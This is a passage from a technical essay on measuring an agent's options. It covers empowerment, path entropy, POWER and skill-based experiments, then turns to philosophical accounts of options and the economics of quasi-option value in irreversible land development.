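Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment measures only control over where the agent is after exactly n steps. In one small environment, its value alternates between odd and even n, so it never settles as the horizon grows. They add that it leaves out the states visited on the way. Suppose two tourists will each spend the night in one of two cities. The first can stop for lunch at either of two villages and still go on to either city. The second can also choose between two villages, but her choice determines which city she reaches. Both have 1 bit of empowerment over where they sleep, though the first has four possible routes and the second only two. POWER would reflect the difference, because some goals reward the choice of village as well as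 the city. Turner and colleagues accept that measuring control over whole routes instead of final states could repair empowerment.

### Paths and mere randomness

Counting whole routes also causes problems. Someone walking three blocks east and three blocks north through a regular street grid can choose among 20 shortest routes (4.3 bits), all of which end at the same corner. Whether these count as 20 options or one depends on whether she cares which route she takes. A more serious problem is that a route can vary without anyone choosing the variation.

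Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed that intelligent behaviour might come from keeping many future histories accessible. For a physical system now in state x(0), they define the causal path entropy over the next τ seconds as

$$S_c = -k_B \int \Pr(\text{path}\,|\,x(0))\,\ln \Pr(\text{path}\,|\,x(0))$$

where the integral runs over all paths and k_B is a physical constant that sets the units. They then apply a force that pushes the system in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest. In their simulations a particle moved to the centre of its box, and a cart swung up a hanging pole and kept it upright. In a puzzle modelled on tests of tool use in animals, a disc too wide to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it and so released a third disc that had been stuck inside. Two other discs pulled on a string together to bring an object within reach.

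Later work adopted the idea as a measure of freedom. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) assigns equal probability to all available future paths, so a new state's probability is proportional to the number of paths it opens. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes path entropy as a measure of the diversity of an agent's future options. That description holds if every branch in the tree of futures is one the agent can choose. But Wissner-Gross and Freer's formula does not distinguish the agent's actions from events that affect it. In their simulations, the branching came from a heat bath that gave the moving parts random kicks, and they state that the force vanishes if the system and its environment are deterministic.

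The physicist Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, worked out what follows. When the next state depends only on the present one, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. If the noise in each step follows a bell curve with variance ν, then in one dimension the entropy of a step, in bits, is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\,\nu)$$

The position, the speed and the forces on the system have dropped out of this expression, leaving only the noise. So if the noise is equally strong everywhere, every state has the same path entropy, and the force is zero.

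If the noise differs from place to place, an agent that maximises path entropy favours the noisier places. Doubling the typical size of the random kicks quadruples ν and adds exactly 1 bit per step. A pedestrian who maximised path entropy would leave a dry pavement for an icy one, because slipping makes her route less predictable. If her random movements were twice as large on the ice, she would gain 10 bits of path entropy over ten steps but have less control over where she ended up. Empowerment avoids this preference for noise because it subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known.

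Kappen concludes that the published definition cannot explain the behaviour of the particle or the cart. The walls in these simulations were elastic, so a path that bounces is the mirror image of one that continues, and path entropy does not depend on position. It would if the walls absorbed the particle. He leaves open that hidden variables might explain the tool and string puzzles, since his sum applies only when one observes the full state. He also notes that path entropy diverges if time is continuous, and that the natural fix, measuring entropy relative to some reference motion, requires a reference that Wissner-Gross and Freer do not give. The simulations are therefore poor evidence that maximising path entropy produces the behaviour they show.

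### An ant, a ball and 42 variables

Someone could list the places in the lobby by hand, but a robot's joint angles vary continuously and can't be listed, so an agent has to learn which outcomes it can tell apart. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this by teaching the agent *skills*. A skill is a way of behaving that the agent can keep up for some time and that reacts to what happens. Each skill is labelled with a vector z.

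Training runs in two phases. In the ant experiments a first policy controls the agent for 100 steps and brings it to some state s₀. The agent then draws a skill at random and follows it for 300 steps. Afterwards a classifier, a neural network, looks at s₀ and a later state s₊ and estimates which skill the agent was using. The skills earn reward when the classifier can recognise them, so they come to produce outcomes that differ from one another. If q(z|s₀,s₊) is the probability that the classifier gives to the true skill and p(z) is the probability of drawing it, then

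$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q(z\,|\,s_0,s_+)}{p(z)}\right] \le I(Z;S_+\,|\,s_0)$$

The right-hand side is the information that these skills carry into later states. Empowerment is the maximum of this information over all sets of skills, so the left-hand side is also a lower bound on the empowerment of s₀. The first policy receives an estimate of this lower bound as its reward, so it learns to bring the agent to states where the agent can do many distinguishable things.

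In one set of experiments, a simulated four-legged ant shared a closed arena with a ball. When the researchers defined empowerment over all 42 variables of the scene, including joint angles and the positions of ant and ball, the ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there until its skills sent it off in different directions. When they kept the same body, arena and laws of motion but defined empowerment over the ball's position alone, the ant went to the ball, and its skills kicked and dribbled it in different directions. The ball began at the centre in this second version, so the ant might have walked there anyway, but seeking room to walk would have given it no reason to move the ball. In a third task, where empowerment was defined over only the positions of three cubes, a robot gripper moved in behind the cubes and then knocked them about.

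Ji and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, which both measure control by fixed sequences of actions. VIM, from 2015, tries to reconstruct the sequence from where the agent started and ended. LatentGCE, from 2020, learns a simplified linear model of the environment, for which a formula gives the capacity. Neither method moved the ant to the centre or reliably brought it to the ball. LatentGCE sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where the ant could do little with it. Neither method had complete public code, so the researchers wrote their own versions, and the comparison depends on how well those match the originals. On a simple pendulum, their version of LatentGCE did find the upright position, as the original had.

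### High scores for tiny movements

One variant of the method followed the definition of empowerment more strictly, by training the classifier only on skills that began at the recorded starting state. This worked when the only variables were the ball's position or the cubes, but failed with all 42 variables. The ant hardly moved, yet its estimated empowerment was high, because the classifier had learned to recognise skills by tiny changes in the ant's state and the skills had been trained to produce them.

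By a rough count, an ant has more options when it twitches in place than when it travels around the arena. The experiment records the ant's position on a grid of 576 tiles, each one square metre. An ant that could reach any tile at will would have log₂ 576, or 9.2 bits, of choice. If it stood still and held each of its eight leg joints at one of three distinguishable angles, it would have 3⁸ = 6,561 postures, or 12.7 bits. In a continuous world without noise, the number of postures has no limit, because each angle can always be divided more finely.

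In three ways, Ji and colleagues limit which differences make two outcomes separate options. They add random noise to the classifier's training states, so that changes smaller than the noise do not count. They also restrict the form of the classifier. With a more flexible one, the ant's skills in the ball task moved the ball over only 280 of the 576 tiles, against 539 with the standard method. Finally, they choose by hand which variables count, because otherwise an agent can gain empowerment by disturbing things it controls that do not matter. This choice restricts only the classifier, but the agent still observes everything when it acts.

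The choice of what counts as a separate option matters most in Craftax-Classic, a survival game in the style of Minecraft with 17 actions and an observation of 1,345 numbers. Only the 12 inventory numbers were used to tell options apart. If health, hunger and thirst had counted too, the agent would have benefited from being able to set each to many levels, including by getting hurt. With the inventory alone, the agent collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. It dodged or killed zombies, because it could not control anything once dead, and early in training it built shelters out of plants and tables. It unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode without any reward for them, against about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explores without an external reward. Training lasted one billion steps according to the paper's text but two billion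 according to its list of settings, so the comparison may be less fair than it looks.

The number of achievements also followed the empowerment estimate only loosely. A version that throughout used an unnormalised reward for its skills unlocked more than nine achievements, but its score was no longer a lower bound on empowerment. The experiments with the ant and the ball are better evidence for what the objective itself does, because changing what counted as a separate option changed the behaviour.

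### Letting the agent choose the distinctions

A designer who knows the task can pick the inventory or the ball, but an agent that builds its own world model must decide for itself what to distinguish. Ordinary empowerment is a bad guide to that decision. A thermometer with eight readings allows up to 3 bits of control, while one with two readings allows at most 1, so an agent that chooses its model by empowerment has a reason to prefer fine distinctions whether or not it can use them.

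Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, propose *representational empowerment* instead. It treats changes to the model as the actions and the models that result as the outcomes, so a model scores well if the agent can reliably develop it in many directions. Taken literally, this has the old problem in a new place, since ten rewordings of one model would count as ten outcomes. The researchers therefore compare models only by Γ, the list of goals that the agent achieves when it plans with the model and carries out the plan:

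$$\max_{p(u)} I(U;\Gamma(Z_T)\,|\,Z_0)$$

Here U is a sequence of T changes, Z₀ is the present model together with a library of reusable parts, and Z_T is the model and library after those changes. If ten rewordings achieve the same goals, they now score 0 bits.

Dai and colleagues tested this in simulations where an agent had to discover which variables cause changes in which others. Before each experiment, the agent chose to observe the results in two, four or eight levels, and finer readings were generally noisier. The simulations used 30 random causal networks of ten variables each, and the agent could run 1,000 experiments per task. The researchers scored the agent's causal graph from 0 to 1, combining the share of true links it found with the share of its links that were true.

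| How the agent chose the level of detail | How it chose the experiment | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Representational empowerment | Ordinary empowerment | 0.70 |
| Representational empowerment | At random | 0.51 |
| At random | Ordinary empowerment | 0.38 |
| At random | At random | 0.37 |
| Ordinary empowerment | Ordinary empowerment | 0.12 |

Ordinary empowerment was useful for deciding what to do in the world but worse than chance when it also set the level of detail. It favoured the finest readings however noisy they were. With representational empowerment, the agent adapted to the noise but did not always choose the most reliable level. It chose the middle level in 63 per cent of decisions when the middle level was the most reliable, and the finest in 97 per cent when the finest was. When the coarsest readings were the most reliable, it still chose the finest 91 per cent of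 the time, because with 1,000 experiments it could average out the noise and keep the detail. With only 20 experiments, it chose the coarsest in 59 per cent of decisions.

Seventy people did a similar task, with flasks whose temperature, colour and weight affected one another. They chose the middle level most often, in 43 per cent of decisions. Those who chose it more often reached somewhat more goals (a correlation of 0.24), but this does not show that choosing it was the cause.

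In a final experiment, a language model proposed new concepts and rules for two kinds of simple grid game, instead of the researchers supplying a set of distinctions. The agent kept the proposals that let it achieve enough extra test goals to outweigh a penalty for keeping them. It kept a general rule for fetching a key before going on and dropped one for picking up an object at a particular square. The researchers compared it with a "Hoarder" that kept every proposal that worked reliably. On games that neither had trained on, the selective agent succeeded 47 and 48 per cent of the time and the Hoarder 3 and 6 per cent. These are averages over three runs, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

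Every method succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time in one of the new games, which required putting one object next to another. During training, the language model had proposed only test goals that concerned a single object or the agent itself. Even if the language model proposed the concept "next to", no test goal needed it, so the agent had no reason to keep it.

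## Noise, ignorance and options the agent cannot use

An agent that has settled which outcomes count as different must still be able to bring about the one it picks. Suppose the light switch is now unreliable, so that with probability f the lamp does the opposite of what the switch position calls for. The agent knows f but cannot foresee any particular failure. After it chooses a position, the remaining uncertainty about the lamp is H(f), the entropy of an event with probability f. The lamp's entropy is at most 1 bit, which it reaches if the agent uses both positions equally often. The agent's empowerment is therefore 1 − H(f). The table also shows POWER, the average over random goals used earlier to compare the four doors.

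| Probability f of the opposite result | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 bits | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 0.63 |

If the switch fails one time in ten, the agent loses almost half its control in bits, but only a fifth of what the switch adds to POWER. The loss in bits looks large because, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, capacity describes many uses of a channel, not a single use. Someone sending a message with 1,000 flicks of this switch could get about 530 bits across with hardly any errors, and would need the rest of the flicks to correct the failures. If each failure tripped a fuse, so that everyone could see which flicks had failed, about 900 bits would get across. An agent that measures its control in bits would also prefer two of the faulty switches on separate lamps (1.06 bits) to one perfect switch (1 bit).

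How useful a switch is to an agent depends on how well the agent can predict the result. A switch that does the opposite nine times in ten is as good as one that works nine times in ten, because an agent that knows this can press the other way.

The agent must also be able to perceive the result. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, proves that an agent's one-step empowerment cannot exceed either the capacity from its actions to the world or the capacity from the world to its senses. For example, an agent that sets a dial with eight settings but reads the effect from a gauge with two readings has at most 1 bit of empowerment. Empowerment can be zero even when both capacities are large, if the agent's actions affect only parts of the world it cannot sense.

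### Ignorance of the situation

Now suppose the switch never fails, but the electrician tossed a coin to decide which way round to connect it. An agent that knows the wiring has 1 bit. For an agent that does not know it, "up" and "down" each turn the lamp on with probability one half. This is the same as a switch with f = 0.5, so the agent has 0 bits. Capdepuy gives the same example as a logic gate that outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. The agent sets one input and the environment sets the other at random.

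In an intermediate case, a label shows the wiring and nine labels in ten are correct. An agent that reads the label has 0.53 bits, the same as if it knew the wiring but the switch failed one time in ten. Noise and ignorance lower the score for a single flick in the same way, but they differ because an agent can often reduce its ignorance.

Salge and colleagues state the general rule, which they credit to Capdepuy. Let R be the true state of the world and K whatever the agent knows about it, which they call its *context*. Then

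$$E_{\text{free}} \le E(K) \le E(R)$$

Here E_free is the empowerment of an agent that knows nothing about its present state beyond how likely each state is. E(K) is the average empowerment of an agent that knows K, and E(R) is the average for an agent that knows the state completely. For the switch with the label, the three values are 0, 0.53 and 1 bit.

The inequality holds because mutual information is convex in the channel. Suppose the agent fixes one way of using the switch, such as tossing a coin before each flick. An agent that does not know the state faces a blend of the channels that belong to the possible states. Convexity means that the blend carries at most the average of what the separate channels carry:

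$$I_{\text{blend}}(A;O) \le \sum_r p(r)\, I(A;O\,|\,r)$$

The blend mixes outcomes that would have identified an action in one state with the effects of other actions in other states. An agent that knows the state can also choose a different way of acting in each state, which can raise the terms on the right but never lower them. Together these steps give E_free ≤ E(R), and the same reasoning applies when the agent learns only part of the state. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) argues more briefly that knowing more cannot reduce what an agent can do, because the agent can always ignore what it knows.

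An agent that doesn't know where it is may lose only part of its empowerment, or none. Capdepuy describes an agent on a line of three cells that can step left, step right or stay, but can't move past the ends. At either end it has 1 bit of empowerment. If it is equally likely to be at either end and doesn't know which, it has only 0.58 bits, because each action now has two possible results. On a line of two cells it has 1 bit whether or not it knows where it is, because "left" always leads to the left cell and "right" to the right one. On the three-cell line, the agent can also recover its full bit without looking, by stepping left twice, which always puts it at the left end.

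The inequality concerns averages, so a particular piece of news can still lower the agent's score. For example, an agent is in a room whose only door leads to the garden, and there is a 50% chance that the door is locked. If the agent tries the door, it reaches the garden half the time and otherwise stays in the room. Its score is 0.32 bits before it knows whether the door is locked. Finding out raises the score to 1 bit if the door is unlocked and lowers it to 0 bits if the door is locked, for an average of 0.5 bits.

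Learning how the lamp is wired therefore raises the agent's freedom from 0 bits to 1, although nothing in the house has changed. Whether the agent has a reason to find out depends on which variant of empowerment it uses as its score. Klyubin and his co-authors distinguish an "objective" variant, calculated from the true state, from a "subjective" one, calculated only from what the agent has sensed. A working switch already gives the agent 1 bit of objective empowerment before it reads the label, so reading it adds nothing. If the label is always correct, though, reading it adds 1 bit of subjective empowerment. The decision rule can count this gain only if the states in the world model include what the agent knows as well as how the lamp is wired.

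An agent that cannot observe the present state directly can only infer it from its whole history of actions and observations. That history soon becomes too large to use, so Klyubin and colleagues propose replacing it with a small automaton that updates its memory after each action and observation. They rate an automaton by how far its memory raises empowerment above E_free, which the agent can estimate without any information from outside. E_free alone could not guide the agent's choices, because it has the same value for every state. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a recent primer on such measures, also states that an agent has to tell states apart before empowerment can drive its actions.

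### Feedback during the action

An agent can also learn about its situation while acting. With the revolving door, a plan fixed in advance (open-loop) gave 0 bits, and a plan that reacted to what the agent saw (closed-loop) gave 1 bit. The same happens with the unknown wiring if the agent has two flicks and only the lamp's final state counts, because the first flick reveals the wiring.

Feedback makes control harder to measure, because the agent's actions now depend on what it observes. If a lamp flickers at random and an agent raises a flag each time it comes on, the agent controls the lamp no more than the man with the umbrella controlled the rain. Capdepuy therefore replaces mutual information with *directed information*, which the information theorist James Massey described in 1990:

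$$I(A^n \to O^n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A^t;O_t\,|\,O^{t-1})$$

At each step t, this sum adds the information that the actions up to then give about the next observation beyond what earlier observations give. The flag gives no further information about the next flicker, so it adds nothing to the sum. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) treats this version as the proper starting point because it covers agents with and without feedback.

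Closed-loop empowerment over the whole course of events is never lower than open-loop empowerment over the final state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain that a fixed list of actions is one of the policies available to an agent with feedback, and that for fixed lists directed information equals mutual information. The final state is part of the course of events, so including the earlier states cannot reduce the mutual information.

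The difference can be large enough to reverse an agent's choice. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) built a grid world in which a narrow corridor leads to an open square laid out like a chessboard. On one colour the agent can move only left or right, and on the other only up or down. Any other action sends it to a trap in the corner, from which it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. A permitted move sometimes leaves the agent where it was.

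An agent that fixes its actions in advance soon loses track of the colour it is standing on and falls into the trap. Gregor and his co-authors calculated this agent's exact empowerment for sequences of one to six actions. Empowerment was low in the square and fell as the sequences grew longer, so an agent that maximised it would stay in the corridor. An agent that looked at its position before each step learned to reach places all over the square. Salge and colleagues had expected feedback to make little difference in most settings. The grid was designed to make feedback matter, so it does not show how often that expectation fails. It does show that maximising an open-loop measure can lead an agent away from the place where it could do the most.

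### Potential and effective empowerment

So far, the agent has been able to use any policy that exists, but there may be policies it has not mastered. Suppose a friend offers Ben, the cyclist, her helicopter for the evening. For each of 64 landing sites, some way of working the controls in response to the instruments would take the helicopter there. This choice of sites is worth 6 bits, compared with 2 bits for the bicycle. But Ben cannot fly, and the helicopter stays on the ground whatever he tries.

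Capdepuy distinguished the control a state makes possible from the control an agent realises. Ji, Levine and colleagues call these potential and effective empowerment in *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026). Effective empowerment is the information that a given set of skills carries into later states, and potential empowerment is the most that any set of skills could carry. With his present skills, Ben has 0 bits of effective empowerment in the helicopter and 2 bits on the bicycle, although the helicopter has greater potential empowerment.

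Maximising the two quantities also leads to different behaviour. Ji and her co-authors describe a hiker on a mountain with many trails down from the summit. Potential empowerment is highest at the summit, so a hiker who maximises it climbs up and stays there. A set of skills with high effective empowerment takes the hiker down a different trail each time. In the experiments with the ant and the ball, they likewise describe one policy as gathering empowerment and the skills as spending it.

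Gregor and colleagues write that a possibility is useless to an agent that cannot learn to exploit it, yet an agent that scores states by potential empowerment alone may collect such possibilities. An agent that scores states by its present skill would never choose a helicopter it cannot yet fly, even if it had a year for lessons. They recommend that an agent aim for the states where it expects to have the most control after learning, which requires it to predict its own progress as well as the behaviour of the world.

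*The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that in a finite world, potential empowerment sets a lower limit on how much an agent can gain by adapting to a goal it learns only later, provided that no kind of goal is more likely than another. If some kinds are more likely, a state with high empowerment may give the agent no such gain. In a continuous world, a state can have unlimited empowerment and still allow almost no gain.

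### What a capable agent must have learned

Ben lacks skill largely because he does not know which movements lead where. Gregor and colleagues nevertheless argue that agents can often control an environment perfectly well without understanding much about it, citing programs that learn only how much reward to expect from each action. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent that can reach many different goals over many steps must have a model of its environment.

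Their theorem concerns a finite world that the agent observes completely, with fixed probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. A goal of depth n is a series of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such series. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who knows how the agent acts for each goal can calculate an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

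$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

An agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 100 must have learned the switch's 0.9 probability of working to within about 0.045. This margin of error shrinks as the agent succeeds more often or can handle deeper goals.

In the proof, a questioner offers the agent two incompatible goals and sees which one it pursues. For the switch, the goals might be to make it work exactly eight times in ten flicks or exactly nine times, and the agent shows its choice by its first action. The chances are 19 and 39 per cent, so a perfect agent chooses nine. Offered nine or ten, it again chooses nine, because ten has a chance of only 35 per cent. From these two choices, the questioner can infer, without inspecting the agent's program, that the probability of success lies between 9/11 and 10/11, or between 0.82 and 0.91.

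Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and his co-authors construct an agent that is optimal for every immediate goal whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities can't be inferred from its behaviour. They also tested agents that fall short of the theorem's conditions. In a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, all their trained agents failed completely at some goals. The probabilities estimated from the agents' choices were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

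The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan or to count its options. It also does not contradict Gregor and colleagues' observation about agents that learn to maximise a single reward, because such an agent need not be able to do anything else. The theorem does apply to an agent with great effective freedom over long tasks, at least if that freedom extends to goals as exacting as "exactly nine times in ten". *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond fully observed worlds and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

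Real agents are rarely competent at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that any deterministic agent that acts on the present state and the goal, and is less than optimal, will fail badly at some sufficiently deep goal, however generous the permitted failure rate. They therefore test knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. If the agent does well on these goals, the error for that transition is at most

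$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

For the switch with δ = 0.1 and n = 100, this is about 0.017 instead of 0.045. The improvement is greatest for goals of moderate depth, because the second term remains however large n becomes. The procedure also needs the true probability to certify the agent's estimate, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a known mechanism but cannot discover an unknown one.

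Partial knowledge may be enough for an agent that wants freedom, or it may be useless, depending on which parts the agent knows. Lu and colleagues give the example of website tasks, where success often depends on a single step such as logging in. An agent that doesn't know how to log in could know every page behind the login perfectly and still be unable to reach any of them.

### Whether options depend on beliefs

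Philosophers disagree about whether something an agent does not know it can do is an option at all. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions rather than physical actions. One of his examples, quoted in *What are our options? (again)*, concerns a hiker who comes to a raging creek. Wading across would be best, and she is able to do it, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden suggests that it is not true that she ought to cross. On his view, her options are decisions, such as deciding to wade in or deciding to turn back.

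Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, sets out three conditions that Hedden originally placed on an option: the agent must be able to do it, she must believe that she can, and anyone in the same mental state must have the same options. The last condition is meant to ensure that a rational person can know her options and isn't blamed for missing one she could not have known about. Koon argues that it conflicts with the first. For any person at any moment, there could be someone in exactly the same mental state whom lightning is about to kill. This second person can no longer do anything, so she has no options. The last condition then implies that the first person has none either, and since she could be anyone, that nobody ever has any options.

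Koon concludes that a person's options depend partly on the outside world, even if options are decisions. In another of his examples, a guardian angel would step in if a man were about to decide to jump into a woodchipper, but would let him decide to invest his savings or gamble them away. The angel removes one possible decision without changing anything in the man's mind. The man can still decide to invest or gamble, and people can still criticise him for gambling. Koon prefers to define options as combinations of the smallest movements a person can consciously control. People are mistaken about these options less often than they would be if "ford the creek" counted as one.

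In the earlier example of the room with a garden door, the agent may not know that the door is unlocked. On Hedden's account, this agent and a double behind a locked door both have the option of deciding to try the handle, but going into the garden is not itself an option for either. On Koon's account, both can press the handle, but only the agent behind the unlocked door can walk through.

Koon still gives beliefs a role, because he distinguishes what a person ought to do given her beliefs from what she ought to do given her evidence. Walking through the door is an option relative to her beliefs only if she believes she can, and relative to her evidence only if she ought to believe she can. If she has just heard someone go out that way, it may be an option relative to her evidence even though she has not concluded that she can do the same.

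A measure in bits can accommodate much of both views because it separates the agent's choices from their results. The choices can be decisions, as Hedden wants, while the true capacity from those decisions to outcomes depends on the lock, as Koon wants. The agent has 1 bit of capacity when this is calculated from the true state. If the calculation uses the agent's beliefs instead, the capacity is 0.32 bits when the agent thinks the door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, and 0 bits when it is sure the door is locked.

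Such a measure also doesn't need a sharp line between believing and not believing that one can do something. Koon reports that Hedden later dropped the condition about belief because he could not fit uncertainty about one's options into decision theory. Someone may correctly believe that she can walk a tightrope across a canyon but still have good reason not to try if she is less than certain. In the decision rule, her uncertainty changes the probabilities of the outcomes.

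An agent that is unsure whether the door is locked can calculate that finding out would raise its average from 0.32 to 0.5 bits, so it has a reason to check. But if it has never noticed the door, its world model doesn't include trying the handle, so it counts 0 bits and has no reason to look for more.

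## Irreversible steps and the prospect of learning more

An agent must often decide whether to keep its alternatives open until information arrives that could help it choose. An *irreversible step* is an action after which the agent can no longer return to some earlier state. Whether to take such a step depends on what the agent predicts it could still undo afterwards and what it expects to have learned by the time it next has to choose.

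Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, usually with the example of wild land that an owner can build on but can't restore afterward. They measure outcomes by their benefits rather than in bits, so their agent values freedom of choice only as a means to those benefits.

### Developing or preserving a piece of land

Suppose developing the land pays the owner 2 in the first period and 4 in the second. Preserving it pays nothing in the first period. In the second period, the wild land turns out to be worth either 10 or 0, with equal probability, perhaps because a plant that grows there may or may not yield a medicine. If she has preserved the land, she can still develop it in the second period for a payoff of 4.

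If she will learn nothing before her second decision, she can only go by the average. If she preserves the land at first, she would then leave it wild, because wild land is worth 5 on average and developing it then is worth 4. Preserving is therefore worth 5 in total. Developing at once is worth 2 + 4 = 6, so she develops at once.

Now suppose she will know by the second period what the wild land is worth. If it is worth 10 she will keep it, and if it is worth 0 she will develop it and get 4. Preserving is now worth

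$$\tfrac12 \cdot 10 + \tfrac12 \cdot 4 = 7$$

so she should preserve. The land, the payoffs and the odds are the same as before, and only her prediction of what she will know has changed. *Quasi-option value* is the value of what she will learn, given that she puts off the irreversible step. Here it is 7 − 5 = 2. If the information arrives only with probability λ, preserving is worth 5 + 2λ, which is more than 6 when λ is above 1/2.

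The number of options does not depend on λ. Preserved land has two possible uses in the second period (1 bit), and developed land has one (0 bits). An owner who valued only freedom, for its own sake, would therefore always preserve the land. For an owner who values freedom as a means, having that choice is worth nothing if she will learn nothing, because she would leave the land wild anyway.

### Why averages favour the irreversible step

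Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, showed that planners who ignore the prospect of learning are biased toward the irreversible step. If B is the uncertain value of the wild land, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(B,4)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[B],4)$$

The left side is the value of choosing after B is known, which is 7 in the example. The right side is the value of choosing by the average, which is 5. Once land is developed, there is no choice left to make, so its value contains no maximum and using averages causes no error. The mistake can therefore understate the value of preserving but not the value of developing.

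Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, say that cost-benefit analyses often replace uncertain quantities with their averages, and they describe quasi-option value as the correction. One can think of this value as a tax on developing. An owner who ignores learning values developing at 6 and preserving at 5, so she develops. A tax of 2 would lower the value of developing to 4, and she would preserve, which is the right choice if the information is coming.

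An irreversible step can still be right. If developing paid 4 in the first period instead of 2, it would be worth 8 in total, against 7 for preserving with learning. The quasi-option value would still be 2, but preserving would leave the owner worse off by 1. Quasi-option value is never negative, but the net benefit of preserving can be. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the economist A. Myrick Freeman had confused the two.

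They agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of a proper analysis, not a separate input, so an owner who has already allowed for learning should not add it again. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, similarly argues that subsidizing people by the value of future information corrects the choices of those who ignore it but distorts the choices of those who already consider it. When developing is worth 8, an owner who counted the quasi-option value of 2 twice would value preserving at 9 and wrongly choose it.

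*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) also shows that quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole, although the latter bounds it. In the original example, information is worth 1 to the owner because it raises the best total she can get from 6 to 7. The quasi-option value is 2 because learning raises the value of preserving from 5 to 7. The two values differ because the first half of that rise only brings preserving level with developing, at 6.

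### Waiting without learning

Putting off a step can be worthwhile even if the agent learns nothing new, because the agent can still take the step later. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, calls the value of this option the *simple option value* and shows that an agent that considers only quasi-option value can make the wrong choice. The simple option value is zero in the land example, because an owner who had preserved the land and learned nothing would not develop it.

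Simple option value is not zero in one of Traeger's examples. An irreversible investment costs 1 and returns either 4 or 0 with equal chance, so investing now gains 1 on average. An investor who waits one period will learn which return she would get, so she will invest only if it is 4, and gain 3 half the time. If a gain next period counts β times as much as one now, with β below 1, waiting is worth 1.5β, and she should wait when β is above 2/3. Of this 1.5β, β is simple option value, because she could invest next period without having learned anything. The other 0.5β is quasi-option value. If she compared only the quasi-option value with the immediate gain of 1, she would invest at once whatever the value of β.

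Traeger's rule is to act now only if the expected gain over never acting exceeds the sum of the two values. For the land, this gain is 6 − 5 = 1 and the sum is 2, so the owner waits. Writers on finance instead use the Dixit–Pindyck option value, which is the value of the best choice between acting now and later, with learning, minus the value of the best choice between acting now and never. For the land, it is 7 − 6 = 1, and a positive value means the agent should wait. This is a more direct test, but it combines the gain from learning with the gain from being able to act later.

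### Learning that requires a step

In the cases so far, the owner gets the information whatever they do. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, where only development produces the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California, and that need strengthens the case for drilling some.

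The land example illustrates this if payoffs are proportional to area. Suppose the owner will learn what the wild land is worth only if she develops a tenth of it now. That tenth pays 0.6 over both periods, and the remaining nine tenths are worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, for a total of 6.9. Developing everything gives 6 and developing nothing gives 5. A smaller trial would be better if she learned as much from it. If she learned more from a larger plot, the best size could lie anywhere between none of the land and all of it.

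Fisher and Hanemann think that independent learning is usually more relevant to wild land, because the main uncertainty is about what preservation is worth. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of native plants without anyone building on the site. But which kind of learning applies is an empirical question, so an agent must predict both whether information will come and which of its actions would produce it.

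### Wrong and uncertain beliefs about undoing

Suppose the owner expects to learn what the wild land is worth, but wrongly thinks she could restore it at no cost. She then expects to collect 2 from developing now and to face the same choice in the second period as if she had preserved the land. She values developing at 2 + 7 = 9 and prefers it to preserving, which she correctly values at 7. In fact developing is worth 6, so her mistake leaves her 1 worse off.

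In this example, her false belief about what she can undo leads to a worse choice only when she has something to learn. If no information is coming, she would value developing at 2 + 5 = 7, because she plans to restore the land afterwards. She would get only 6, but that is still more than the 5 she would get from preserving.

An agent may also be unsure whether a step is irreversible. If the owner thinks development is permanent with probability p and expects to learn what the wild land is worth, developing is worth 9 − 3p, so she should preserve only if p is above 2/3. At p = 1/2 she would develop and expect 7.5. If she could first find out whether restoration is possible, she would develop if it is (9) and preserve if it is not (7), for an average of 8. A test is therefore worth up to 0.5 to her. An owner who wanted only to maximise expected bits would preserve at any p above zero, because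 developing leaves her 1 − p bits on average.

Mäler analyses uncertain irreversibility when the amount of development can vary and each additional unit brings less benefit than the last. He proves that the best amount to develop lies between the best amounts for reversible and permanent development, and that this amount falls as p rises. This argument for caution holds even if no further information arrives.

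### When better information favours committing

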